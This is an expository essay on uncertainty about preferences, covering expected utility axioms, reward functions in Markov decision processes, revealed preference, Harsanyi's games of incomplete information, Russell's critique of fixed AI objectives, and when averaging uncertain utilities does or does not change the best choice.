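# Uncertainty about preferences in decision theory, economics and AI

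## What a utility function is, and who might be unsure of it

Decision theory is the study of how to choose, given what one believes and what one wants. Economists, statisticians, control engineers and AI researchers all use versions of it. In the standard version, beliefs can be uncertain, and probabilities express how uncertain they are. A utility function represents wants by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. But modellers usually assume that they know this function, partly for convenience and partly on principle.

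People are often unsure which utility function is the right one, however much they know about what will happen. This is called preference uncertainty. A patient choosing between two treatments may have little idea how much she would mind the side effects, and her doctor, who has to advise her, knows even less. An engineer who writes a scoring rule for a hospital's scheduling software may suspect that he has left out something patients care about.

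### From preferences to expected utility

A preference is a comparison between options. Someone strictly prefers one option to another if she wants it more, and is indifferent if she wants both equally. If she can rank a finite list of outcomes without gaps or cycles, numbers can record the ranking. At this stage only their order matters, so 1, 2, 3 records the same ranking as 1, 2, 300.

Order stops being enough once the outcomes are uncertain. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and its expected utility is the average of the utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

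EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If she takes it, she ends up dry but encumbered whatever the weather, an outcome with utility 5. If she leaves it, she gets wet with probability 0.6 (utility 0) and stays dry and unencumbered with probability 0.4 (utility 10). Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so she should take the umbrella.

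If the utilities are instead 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for the free walk, the walker ranks the three outcomes exactly as before. But the gamble is now worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 against a sure 4, so she should leave the umbrella at home. The middle outcome was halfway between the worst and the best in the original numbers, and is now only a third of the way up. The advice changes because her chance of a free walk, 0.4, is between a third and a half.

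Those fractions can be measured, at least in principle, by a method that von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and later writers call the standard gamble. An experimenter offers someone a choice between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and varies the chance of the best until the person is indifferent. That chance is the utility of the middle outcome, on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1. The walker would be indifferent at a chance of one half with the original numbers and one third with the new ones.

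The method also works for money, where it shows that utility isn't always proportional to dollars. According to *2534 Lecture 2*, a set of University of Toronto course notes on utility theory, many people would value an even chance of $200,000 or nothing at about $40,000. If nothing has utility 0 and $200,000 has utility 1, then $40,000 has utility 0.5 for them, though it is only a fifth of the money. The utility function already includes their caution about risk, so it needs no separate correction. The notes also warn that people can easily rank a short list of options, but that getting numerical utilities from them is harder and something of "an art form".

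### The axioms and what they buy

Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave a reason to judge lotteries by their average utility rather than by their worst or most likely outcome. They showed that anyone whose preferences between lotteries meet a few conditions already ranks them by expected utility, for some utility function. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains the modern list of four conditions using an apple, a banana and some chocolate as examples.

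Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she likes the apple at least as much as the banana, and the banana at least as much as the chocolate, then she likes the apple at least as much as the chocolate. Independence means that mixing each of two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which she prefers. Suppose two coins have the same nonzero chance of landing heads. One pays an apple on heads, the other pays a banana on heads, and both pay chocolate on tails. If she prefers apples to bananas, she must prefer the apple coin, whatever the chance of heads. Continuity means that if she ranks the banana between the apple and the chocolate, then for some chance of heads she is indifferent between a banana for certain and a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails.

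The proof uses standard gambles, which give some chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. By continuity, she is indifferent between each outcome and some standard gamble, and that gamble's chance of the best outcome is the outcome's utility. By independence, replacing each prize in a lottery with its equivalent gamble makes the lottery no better or worse to her. After all the replacements, only the best and worst outcomes remain, and the total chance of the best is p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ), the lottery's expected utility. She prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, so she ranks lotteries by expected utility. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms.

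The resulting utility function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that u and a + bu, with b above zero, represent the same preferences, and no other function does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a traveller who ranks Amsterdam below Bangkok below Cardiff, and who is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 represent her preferences, and so do 1, 4 and 5. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared utility with energy, for which mechanics fixes neither a zero nor a unit. Ratios of differences are meaningful (Bangkok is three quarters of the way up on either scale), but a utility of 4 means nothing alone and can't be compared with another traveller's 4. The same freedom to choose the zero and unit causes problems when averaging two candidate utility functions.

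The textbook chapter *Planning with Uncertainty*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, tells students that they should either accept all the axioms and their consequences or work out which axiom to give up. The best-known counterexample is to independence and comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In one version, many people prefer a guaranteed $2,400 to a lottery with 100 tickets that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. If the $2,400 that both options pay on those 66 tickets is removed, the choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33. Many of the same people now choose the $2,500, although no utility function fits both choices.

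Completeness is the most important axiom for preference uncertainty. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that a person has a "clear intuition" about any two events, but conceded that real people may lack one. A person may have no ranking of the two options, not even indifference, in which case her preferences are incomplete. Or she may have a ranking but not know what it is. The theorem doesn't cover this second possibility, because it shows only that a utility function exists, not that anyone can write it down.

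### Rewards, when choices come one after another

Taking an umbrella is a single choice. A robot that delivers parcels makes thousands, and each one changes what it can do next. For problems like this AI researchers mostly use a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, and a reward function r(s, a), which gives a number for each state and action. Usually it also has a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state. The total for a whole run is

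r(s₀, a₀) + γr(s₁, a₁) + γ²r(s₂, a₂) + …

and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total.

This is expected utility again, with whole histories of states and actions as the outcomes. A history's utility is its discounted sum of rewards, and each policy is a lottery over histories. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the robot can serve a near customer for a reward of 8 at once or a far customer for a reward of 10 two steps later. The far trip has utility 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, which is slightly better. But if the robot breaks down on one far trip in ten and earns nothing, that policy's expected utility is 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, and the near customer is the better choice.

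The four axioms alone do not make the utility of a history a sum of this kind. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, worked out what else it takes. If preferences are memoryless, so that steps already taken never reverse a preference between two ways of going on, utility becomes a reward for each step plus a multiple of the utility of what follows. A plain sum of rewards needs a stronger condition. Bowling and colleagues replaced memorylessness with an axiom of their own: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor, at most 1, that depends only on the step. Given that axiom and the other four, the utility of a step t followed by a history h is

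u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

If the discount factor is constant, this expands into the discounted sum above. Ordinary utilities can be multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant without changing the preferences they represent. Rewards can also be multiplied by a positive number, but adding a positive constant to each one would favour longer histories over shorter ones.

Some easily understood goals violate the extra axiom. Suppose a robot has two rooms and two jobs, and should do a different job in each room, but it doesn't matter which job goes in which room. No reward that depends only on the current room and job makes exactly those two policies optimal, because if either job can be optimal in either room, doing the same job in both rooms is also optimal. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reviews results of this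 type, which hold whether one specifies the task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of histories. The usual fix is to add information to the state, such as which job the robot did in the other room. A reward function can therefore replace a utility function over histories when the preferences have the right structure, or when the designer has added enough information to the state to give them that structure.

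### Who is unsure, and of what

So far we have assumed that the person who has the preferences also knows and uses them. That assumption can fail in three ways, which need different remedies.

A person can be unsure of her own preferences. The philosopher L. A. Paul points to experiences that one must have in order to know what they are like. The blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014) presents the challenge that someone choosing whether to have such an experience has no access to her own utility for one of the outcomes, and so apparently cannot apply the expected-utility rule at all. *Uncertain preferences in rational decision* (2020) defends a less drastic view, that such uncertainty is possible and should count in a decision just as uncertainty about worldly facts does.

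People can be unsure of their own preferences whether preferences are mental states or behaviour. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), take preferences to be mental states that help to cause choices, and people can be wrong about their own minds. Many economists have used "preference" as shorthand for behaviour, but people are also often unsure how they would choose.

An observer can be unsure of someone's preferences even when that person has no doubts about them. The observer may be an economist with purchase records, an adviser, or a machine acting on the person's behalf. The observer's evidence is limited. For example, someone may see the walker leave her umbrella at home and know that she put the chance of rain at 0.6. If she chose by expected utility and made no mistake, he can conclude that her indifference point is at or below 0.4, but not whether it is 0.39 or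 0.05.

A designer can be unsure whether the objective he has written down is the one he intended, even though he can see every number in it. Bowling and colleagues mention an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. Its designer must turn that balance into a single reward. He can be quite sure which of two particular rides he prefers and still have no idea whether his formula matches his preferences about all the rides he never thought of, and he cannot find out by rereading the formula.

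These cases can occur together. For example, a machine using a reward function that its designer doesn't trust may be helping a person who is herself unsure of her preferences.

Uncertainty about preferences differs from uncertainty about facts. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended expected utility theory to subjective probabilities. His theory separates states of the world, which people have beliefs about, from outcomes, which they have desires about. Whether it rains is part of the state, but how much a walker would hate being wet is part of her utility function, and she could be unsure of that even while watching the rain. As a rough test, her uncertainty is about preferences if she still doubts how good an outcome is after it has been described as fully as possible. But a modeller can always treat "how much I would hate it" as another unknown fact about the world, and much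 of the mathematics of preference uncertainty depends on doing so.

A change in tastes is different from uncertainty about them. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of a child who wanted to be a firefighter and now prefers to work as a tax accountant. She may have been sure of her preferences at both ages, in which case they changed without any uncertainty. Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish changes that come from learning about the world from changes in what a person fundamentally wants, and allow that a sceptic might deny that the fundamental kind ever happens. It is hard to tell from outside whether someone's tastes have changed. A woman who starts going to the opera at forty may have discovered a taste she had all along or acquired a new one, and she would buy the same tickets in either case.

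## Why economics and AI take the objective as given

An economist predicting ticket sales may not care whether the woman at the opera has discovered an old taste or acquired a new one, since the same utility function fits either way. Statisticians, engineers and AI researchers also usually start from a known utility function, but for different reasons. Economists do so in large part because they changed what they meant by utility.

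### Utility as a summary of choices

Many nineteenth-century economists thought of utility as an amount of pleasure or satisfaction. If they were right, a person could easily misjudge her own utility, just as she can misjudge how much she will enjoy a party. By the 1930s many economists had given up on measuring satisfaction and worked only with rankings of bundles of goods. The American economist Paul Samuelson thought this was still too psychological. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), he wrote that much of the newest theory still showed "vestigial traces" of the old concept of utility. His colleagues admitted that they couldn't know by introspection how utility behaves, and he pointed out that by the same standard they couldn't know the rate at which a shopper would trade one good for another.

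Samuelson proposed to start from purchases instead. Suppose coffee costs $2 and cake $1, and a shopper spends $9 on four coffees and one cake, although one coffee and four cakes would have cost only $6. The next week the prices have swapped. Now she spends $9 on one coffee and four cakes, although four coffees and one cake would have cost only $6. Each week she has turned down the cheaper bundle, and Samuelson's condition for consistent choice rules out this reversal. Economists later proved that if a list of purchases contains no such reversal, either directly or through a chain of other bundles, then some utility function fits the whole list. They can check for reversals from the receipts, without asking what the shopper enjoys.

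This approach became known as revealed preference theory. According to *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, preferences in the classical theory have some content, such as pleasure, and choices follow from them. Revealed preference theory starts with choices, and a preference ordering is only a formal way of representing them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem can be read in the same way, and so can Savage's extension of it. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg give Savage as their example of someone who thinks of preferences as dispositions to choose. If a utility function only summarises how someone would choose between every possible pair of options, then once those choices are settled, she has nothing left to be unsure of about her utility. The completeness axiom matters a great deal here because it assumes a settled answer for every pair, including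 pairs she has never thought about.

In his 1970 Nobel lecture, Samuelson compared maximising in economics with maximising in physics. Physicists find it useful to describe a ball rolling down a slope as if it were trying to minimise a quantity called action, without supposing that the ball has a goal. If utility is likewise only a device for describing behaviour, it makes no sense to ask whether a shopper knows her own utility function.

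The philosophers Meacham and Weisberg object that a theorem about how a person can be represented doesn't show what is in her mind. One can represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller, but it isn't one. Or suppose that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility, and that someone replaces his beliefs and desires with those of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences between options unchanged. The theorem still assigns him the same probabilities and utilities, which no longer match his beliefs and desires.

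An economist could reply that "utility" simply means whatever function the theorem assigns. Meacham and Weisberg think this makes the notion uninteresting. People who have a utility function in this sense maximise its expected value by definition, so there is no point in advising them to do so. And many people would have no utility function, because their choices break the axioms. For example, plenty of shoppers will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer.

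Their argument is about the definition of utility, but it also applies to self-knowledge. Suppose two patients both choose surgery. One is certain that she prefers it, and the other is relying on her best guess about how much she would mind each treatment. If all their other choices match too, an economist will assign them the same utility function. The choice-based definition therefore lets economists avoid the question of whether people know what they want, without showing that they do. That is fine for predicting how many patients will choose surgery, but it doesn't help a doctor whose patient can't decide.

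### Stable tastes as a working rule

Economists who set aside whether people know their own preferences still have to decide how to treat changes in behaviour. They need the concept of tastes, because tastes and expectations together determine what people choose, but they have no good way of studying where tastes come from. In *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg describes this as a fundamental problem for the study of markets.

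In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the Chicago economists George Stigler and Gary Becker recommended treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people, like the Rocky Mountains, which "are the same to all men". They argued that economists should then use changes and differences in prices and incomes to explain why behaviour changes over time and differs between people.

Stigler and Becker's main worry was that a change in tastes can explain anything. An economist can attribute any rise or fall in opera ticket sales to a change in how much people like opera. Explanations based on prices are easier to test, because economic theory predicts that people generally buy less of something when it becomes more expensive, and data can contradict that prediction. Stigler and Becker accepted that nobody could prove their assumption directly, and asked economists to judge it by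 whether it gave more useful results than the alternative.

One of their test cases was the observation that the more good music people hear, the more they want. It looks like a clear example of changing tastes. But on their account people don't want recordings or concert tickets for their own sake. They want music appreciation, M, which they produce from listening time t and skill S:

M = M(t, S)

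Education and past listening both add to S. Suppose a listener's time is worth $20 an hour. As a beginner, she gets one unit of music appreciation from an hour of listening, so a unit costs her $20. With practice she gets two units an hour, so a unit costs $10. She consumes more music appreciation because it has become cheaper, while her utility function U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else, stays the same. In the full model, a beginner's price is somewhat below $20 because an hour of listening also builds her later skill.

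Heroin has the opposite effect in the model. A user wants euphoria, and each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce, so the price of euphoria rises. If his demand for euphoria isn't very sensitive to price, he takes more heroin while getting less euphoria from it. Stigler and Becker concluded that a tax would have a relatively small effect on addicts' use of harmful goods like heroin and a relatively large one on beneficial habits like music. An economist who says only that tastes have changed can't make that prediction.

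Stigler and Becker addressed this advice to people who explain behaviour, and it doesn't require anyone to be sure of her own tastes. But their model assumes that the listener plans a lifetime of listening and knows in advance how her skill will grow. A real beginner may wonder whether she will ever enjoy opera. In their framework, she would be unsure about her future skill, which is a fact about the world, while her utility function would remain fixed and known. Describing her doubt this way doesn't reduce it, and she still has to decide whether to spend the next few years finding out.

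### Someone else supplies the objective

Statisticians take the objective as given for the more practical reason that it belongs to their client. In the 1930s and 1940s Abraham Wald recast statistics as a theory of decisions. A loss function specifies how bad each decision would be in each possible state of the world, and the statistician looks for a decision rule that keeps the expected loss low. Suppose a factory owner has to ship or scrap a batch of batteries that has a 15% chance of being defective. He says that shipping a defective batch would cost him $10,000, and scrapping a good one $1,000. Shipping then has an expected loss of 0.15 × $10,000 = $1,500, against 0.85 × $1,000 = $850 for scrapping, so he should scrap the batch. If he puts the cost of shipping a defective batch at $4,000, the expected loss from shipping falls to $600 and he should ship. The statistician can refine the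 15% estimate by testing more batteries, but she can't learn from those tests how much the owner minds upsetting a customer.

Control engineers do much the same with cost functions. Suppose the temperature of a room is x degrees above its target, and the controller can change it by u degrees. A common choice is to minimise

(x + u)² + ρu²

where the first term penalises the remaining error and the second penalises the effort of correcting it. The best correction is u = −x/(1 + ρ). If the room is 4 degrees too warm, the controller cools it by 2 degrees when ρ is 1, and by only 1 degree when ρ is 3. The physics of the room doesn't determine ρ. It depends on how much the occupants dislike the heat compared with the electricity bill, and the engineer needs a number for it before the calculation can start.

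The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the AI version of this arrangement the standard model, in which "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest". Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces it to Aristotle, who wrote that "we deliberate not about ends, but about means". In the seventeenth century, the theologian Antoine Arnauld added probabilities, proposing that people should maximise the expected value of the outcome. Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility in the eighteenth century, and von Neumann and Morgenstern provided axioms for maximising expected utility in the twentieth. Some early AI researchers tried to imitate human thinking instead, but most of the field came to judge a machine's intelligence by how well it chooses actions to reach its goals.

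Taking the objective as given works very well for games. Russell explains in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that the reward in backgammon can be zero until the game ends, and then a number between −192 and +192 that depends on the stakes and the kind of win. Anyone who knows the rules can write that down. The utility of a position halfway through a game is far more complicated, because it depends on every roll of the dice that might follow, but the machine calculates it. Games and puzzles let researchers study how to achieve an objective without having to find out what it is.

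All of this assumes that the client can supply the right objective. The factory owner may not know whether shipping a defective batch would bother him more like losing $4,000 or $10,000, and whether he should ship depends on the answer. Russell complains that the fields built on optimising objectives offer little guidance on how to identify the objectives people really want. Each specialist can reasonably say that this is someone else's job, but the client may not know how to do it either.

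### Simpler mathematics

A known utility function also keeps problems small enough to solve. According to Russell's *If We Succeed*, the algorithms that economists and operations researchers developed for planning many steps ahead typically handle up to about a million states. A robot with 1,000 possible states and one known reward function has only those states to plan for. If there are instead ten candidate reward functions and the robot can't see which is right, a complete plan must cover every combination of a state and a set of probabilities for the ten candidates. Even if the probabilities come only in steps of a tenth, there are 92,378 such sets, and therefore more than 92 million combinations. Size is now a weaker reason for assuming a known utility function, because AI researchers have since used reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from experience of states and rewards,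 on much larger problems, including Go with its roughly 10¹⁷⁰ positions.

In games with several players, unknown utilities cause a further problem. Suppose two firms compete on price and neither owner knows the other's costs. One owner needs a belief about her rival's costs, a belief about what he thinks her costs are, since that will affect his price, a belief about what he thinks she thinks about his, and so on without end. The economist John Harsanyi worked on this problem in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967). He assumed "to simplify" that each player knows his own payoff function, because otherwise the chains of beliefs would be even more complicated.

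### How Harsanyi handled unknown payoffs

The slides for Russell's 2017 talk, *Provably Beneficial AI*, say that AI, economics, statistics, operations research and control theory all assume utility to be "exogenously specified", meaning that it comes from outside the problem. They add that uncertainty about objectives has been "largely ignored", even though uncertainty has been central to AI since the early 1980s. This claim fits statistics and control theory fairly well. Harsanyi's work is the best test of it, and shows that it fits economics less well, since economists had by then been studying players with unknown payoffs for fifty years.

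John Nash's work on games in the early 1950s concentrated on players who know one another's preferences. Harsanyi read Nash and wondered what would happen if players didn't know these preferences, according to his Econlib biography. He grouped everything a player privately knows into what he called the player's type. A type can include her costs, her tastes, how much risk she would take to get more money, and her beliefs about the other players. He then imagined that a lottery picks everyone's type before the game begins. All the players know the odds, but each sees only her own type.

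Suppose each of the two firms has either low or high costs. The probability that both have low costs is 0.4, the probability that both have high costs is 0.4, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 0.1. An owner with low costs can work out that her rival has low costs with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. She also knows that he gives a probability of 0.8 to her having low costs if his own costs are low, and 0.2 if they are high. Her beliefs about his beliefs, and so on for any number of steps, follow from the same four probabilities, so a modeller doesn't have to specify them separately.

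This turns ignorance of other people's payoffs into ordinary uncertainty about a chance event, like not knowing which cards another player holds. A strategy is now a rule that assigns an action to each of a player's possible types, such as a low price if her costs are low and a high price if they are high. Each player chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, given her own type. Part II of the work shows that the new game's equilibria, where no player can do better by changing only her own strategy, correspond exactly to equilibria of the original game. For this to work, the players' beliefs must all be consistent with a single lottery. That is a strong assumption, though Harsanyi also extended the theory to players whose beliefs are inconsistent.

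The Nobel Prize's page on *John C. Harsanyi* credits him with providing a theoretical foundation for the economics of information. Economists have also used random utility models to infer people's tastes from their choices. Russell knows this literature, and notes in his 2017 essay that his own method of learning rewards from behaviour is related to work in economics. His claim is too broad as a description of economics, because economists have often been unsure of other people's utilities.

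### When the chooser is unsure

Economists have much less often let the chooser be unsure of her own utility. Harsanyi's general definition of incomplete information includes players who don't know their own utility functions. But if nobody knows some part of a player's payoff, Harsanyi replaces it with its expected value before analysing the game. This is an early use of the averaging result that uncertainty about utility makes no difference to the best plan if nobody can learn more about it. Whatever a player does know is part of her type, which Harsanyi assumes she always knows.

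That leaves the possibility that another player knows something about her payoff that she doesn't. Harsanyi's equations allow for this, because one player's payoff can depend on another player's type. In his example, though, each firm knows its own costs. Later economists have mostly applied this idea to unknown facts, such as how much oil lies under a piece of land that several companies want to buy. Rare exceptions include the theory of adaptive utility, in which people learn their tastes from experience.

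Russell's alternative to the standard model is a game of this kind. A person knows the reward function and a machine doesn't, but the machine's payoff is the person's reward. The machine is therefore unsure of its own objective and can learn about it from the person. Harsanyi's mathematics could describe such a game in 1967, so Russell's complaint is stronger as a criticism of how rarely anyone has put a decision-maker in the machine's position. It applies especially to AI, where he wrote in 2022 that researchers still developed almost all systems within the standard model.

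Who is unsure can matter a great deal. Suppose a dealer offers a painting at a fixed price to a buyer who is equally likely to value it at $100 or $60. If she knows her value and the dealer doesn't, the dealer should charge $60, which she will always pay, because a price of $100 would bring in only $50 on average. If she doesn't know her value either, and gambles of this size don't bother her, the dealer can charge the average, $80. As long as she has to decide on the spot, she behaves exactly like someone who is certain that the painting is worth $80 to her, and economists seem to need no separate theory for her. The equivalence fails if she can hang the painting at home for a week before paying, because she may learn her value, and at a price of $80 she would then send the painting back half the time.

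## When uncertainty about utility changes nothing, and when it matters

The buyer who has to decide about the painting on the spot can replace its two possible values with their average. A shopper choosing her lunch can do the same. She likes apples, which have a utility of 0.65 for her. She has never eaten a banana, and thinks she is equally likely to love it (utility 0.9) or not to like it much (utility 0.3). On this scale her favourite meal is worth 1 and going without lunch is worth 0. The banana's average utility is

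0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

so she should buy the apple. She would make the same choice if she had eaten bananas all her life and knew they were worth exactly 0.6 to her. The choice of fruit comes from Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, a doctoral thesis in statistics. His shopper can look at the banana, smell it and ask her friends about it, but she can't taste it before she buys.

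Averaging the utilities makes sense because each one is also a chance in a standard gamble. If she loves bananas, a banana is as good to her as a 0.9 chance of her favourite meal and a 0.1 chance of no lunch. If she doesn't, it is only as good as a 0.3 chance of the meal. While she doesn't know which is true, buying the banana is like tossing a coin to decide which of the two gambles she gets, and her overall chance of the favourite meal is 0.6.

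### The proof for a single choice

Let θ label the candidate utility functions, so that u(o | θ) is the utility of outcome o if candidate θ is the right one, and let P(θ) be the probability of that candidate. Let p(o | d) be the probability that option d leads to outcome o. The value of d is its expected utility under each candidate, averaged over the candidates:

Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_o p(o | d) u(o | θ)

The probability p(o | d) is the same for every candidate, so we can add up over the candidates first:

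Σ_o p(o | d) Σ_θ P(θ) u(o | θ) = Σ_o p(o | d) ū(o)

Here ū(o) is the average utility of outcome o. The right-hand side is the ordinary expected utility of d for someone who knows her utility function is ū. This holds for every option, so the two people rank all the options the same way.

Suppose the shopper can also use a vending machine that drops an apple or a banana with equal probability. The machine is worth 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.775 if she loves bananas and 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.475 if she doesn't, for an average of 0.625. Using the banana's average of 0.6 from the start also gives 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.625.

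Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, call this answer "easy (and well-known)". They wanted to help doctors advise pregnant women about prenatal tests, which can detect Down's syndrome but carry some risk of miscarriage. Their model has more than 70 possible outcomes, and a woman's utilities for them may be related. For example, a woman who especially fears one kind of miscarriage may also fear another. A doctor who must recommend a test without asking her any questions can ignore these relationships, because the recommendation depends only on the average utility of each outcome.

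The average needn't describe anyone, and neither of the shopper's candidates puts the banana at 0.6. The averaging result also doesn't mean that the same recommendation suits everybody. Chajewska and her colleagues criticise doctors' habit of using one "universal" utility function, which had led to a recommendation that every woman over 35 have prenatal testing. They found that the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. A doctor who can't find out how a woman feels does best by using the averages, but one who can ask her can often do better.

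### The proof for a sequence of choices

In an MDP, the outcome is a whole history h of states and actions. If the machine follows a policy π, the probability of a history is

P(h | π) = P(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × …

The starting state and the transitions depend on how the world works, and the actions depend on the policy. If none of these depends on which reward function is right, then θ appears nowhere in the product. The policy's value is

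Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_t γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ | θ)

and changing the order of the sums gives

Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_t γᵗ r̄(sₜ, aₜ)

where r̄ is the average reward for each state and action. Every policy therefore has the same value as it would in an MDP with the known reward function r̄, and the best policy is the same too. The proof still works if the policy can depend on everything that has happened so far, because the history contains no evidence about θ. It also works for histories that never end, as long as the rewards are bounded and the discount factor is below 1.

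Suppose the designer of the delivery robot isn't sure whether serving the far customer should earn a reward of 12 or 6, and thinks the two equally likely. Serving the near customer earns 8 at once, while the far trip takes two steps with a discount factor of 0.9. The far trip is therefore worth either 0.81 × 12 = 9.72 or 0.81 × 6 = 4.86, which average 7.29. If the designer instead gives the robot a known reward of 9 for the far customer, the average of 12 and 6, the trip is also worth 0.81 × 9 = 7.29. With either the uncertain reward or the known one, the robot should go to the near customer, because 8 is more than 7.29.

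Russell states the result for MDPs, control problems, and partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the machine can't see the whole state. He suggests it may be one reason AI researchers neglected uncertainty about rewards for so long. If a robot can't learn anything about the reward function, its designer can average the candidate functions once, before the robot starts, and use standard planning software.

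But he also points out that the result fails if the environment provides further information about the reward function. In ordinary reinforcement learning, for example, the machine receives a number after each step, and that number is evidence about the true reward function. A policy that responds to it will behave differently under different candidate reward functions, so the probability of each history again depends on θ.

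### Information that arrives in time

Suppose the fruit seller offers the shopper a free slice of banana before she decides. If she loves it she will buy the banana, and if not she will buy the apple, so she can expect a utility of

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.775

instead of 0.65. Someone who knows that bananas are worth 0.6 to her would gain nothing from the slice (apart from the slice itself). The two shoppers choose the same fruit when there is no slice, but only the uncertain one has a reason to walk across the market to get it. Eating a whole banana today would also tell her what to buy tomorrow, which gives her a reason to try one.

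Now suppose the information will arrive tomorrow whatever she does today. Cyert and DeGroot, who introduced the theory of adaptive utility in the 1970s, claimed that she should still take it into account in today's choice. Houlding disagrees and thinks she should choose as if no information were coming. For example, suppose she is having dinner tonight with a friend who always serves bananas for dessert. Tomorrow's lunch will then be worth 0.775 on average whichever fruit she buys today, so she should buy the apple, as Houlding says.

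His argument assumes that today's choice doesn't limit tomorrow's. Suppose the shop also sells a pack of two apples, one for each day, and the small saving makes the pack worth 1.4. Without the dinner, two separate apples would be worth 1.3, and trying a banana today would be worth 0.6 + 0.775 = 1.375, so she should buy the pack. With the dinner, buying one apple now and deciding tomorrow is worth 0.65 + 0.775 = 1.425, so she should not buy the pack. Cyert and DeGroot were right about cases like this one, but wrong to claim that the first choice always changes.

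### A world that is related to her tastes

The proof also fails if the probabilities of the outcomes depend on the unknown preferences. This can happen even if the person learns nothing before she chooses. Houlding gives the example of two cake shops. One always sells chocolate cake, and the other sells either carrot or sponge cake, depending on the day. The customer has time to visit only one shop and doesn't know whether she prefers carrot or sponge.

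Suppose chocolate cake is worth 0.6 to her. Her favourite of carrot and sponge is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, but she thinks each is equally likely to be her favourite, so each has an average utility of 0.5. If the second shop's owner picks the day's cake at random, his shop is worth 0.5 to her and she should have the chocolate cake. But if he is good at guessing what his customers like and would pick her favourite 80% of the time, his shop is worth 0.8 and she should go there. If she replaced each cake's utility with its average, she would still value his shop at 0.5 and would wrongly choose the chocolate cake.

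In the proof, p(o | d) is now p(o | d, θ), and we can't move it outside the sum over θ. The modeller can fix the calculation by averaging a cake's utility only over the cases where that cake is on sale. When the second shop is selling carrot cake, the chance that she prefers carrot is 0.8, so carrot cake bought there has an expected utility of 0.8.

The shopkeeper doesn't need to know anything about her personally. In another of Houlding's examples, a kiosk manager stocks either ice cream or hot dogs, depending on the weather he expects, and a customer's tastes depend on the weather too. What he has stocked is evidence about what she will want, unless she already knows what the weather will be.

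### Rules that don't average

A person might also judge options by something other than their average utility. Suppose the only apple left is bruised and worth 0.55. The banana's average of 0.6 is higher, so she should buy it. But if she judges each fruit by its worst case, as some rules for choosing with several possible utility functions do, she will compare 0.3 with 0.55 and buy the apple. If she had known that the banana was worth 0.6, she would have bought it under the same rule.

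People may also dislike not knowing how much they will enjoy something. *Adaptive utility and trial aversion* (Houlding and Coolen, 2011) calls a reluctance to choose options whose utility is very uncertain "trial aversion". If the shopper lowers the banana's value from 0.6 to 0.5 for this reason, she is no longer choosing as if its value were known. However, the standard-gamble argument showed that the banana is as good to her as a 0.6 chance of her favourite meal. If she lowers the value of one and not the other, she has to give up one of that argument's assumptions, such as the independence axiom.

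### Averaging the wrong quantity

The averaging result is about average utilities, but it is easy to average a parameter such as the discount factor by mistake. Suppose a planner can offer his client a reward of 2 now or 10 in twenty steps' time, but isn't sure how patient she is. Her discount factor could be 0.98 or 0.82, with equal probability. Since 0.98²⁰ is about 0.67 and 0.82²⁰ is about 0.02, their average is 0.34, so the later reward is worth 3.4 and she should wait for it. If the planner averaged the discount factors first, he would get 0.9. Since 0.9²⁰ is about 0.12, he would value the later reward at only 1.2 and wrongly choose the immediate one.

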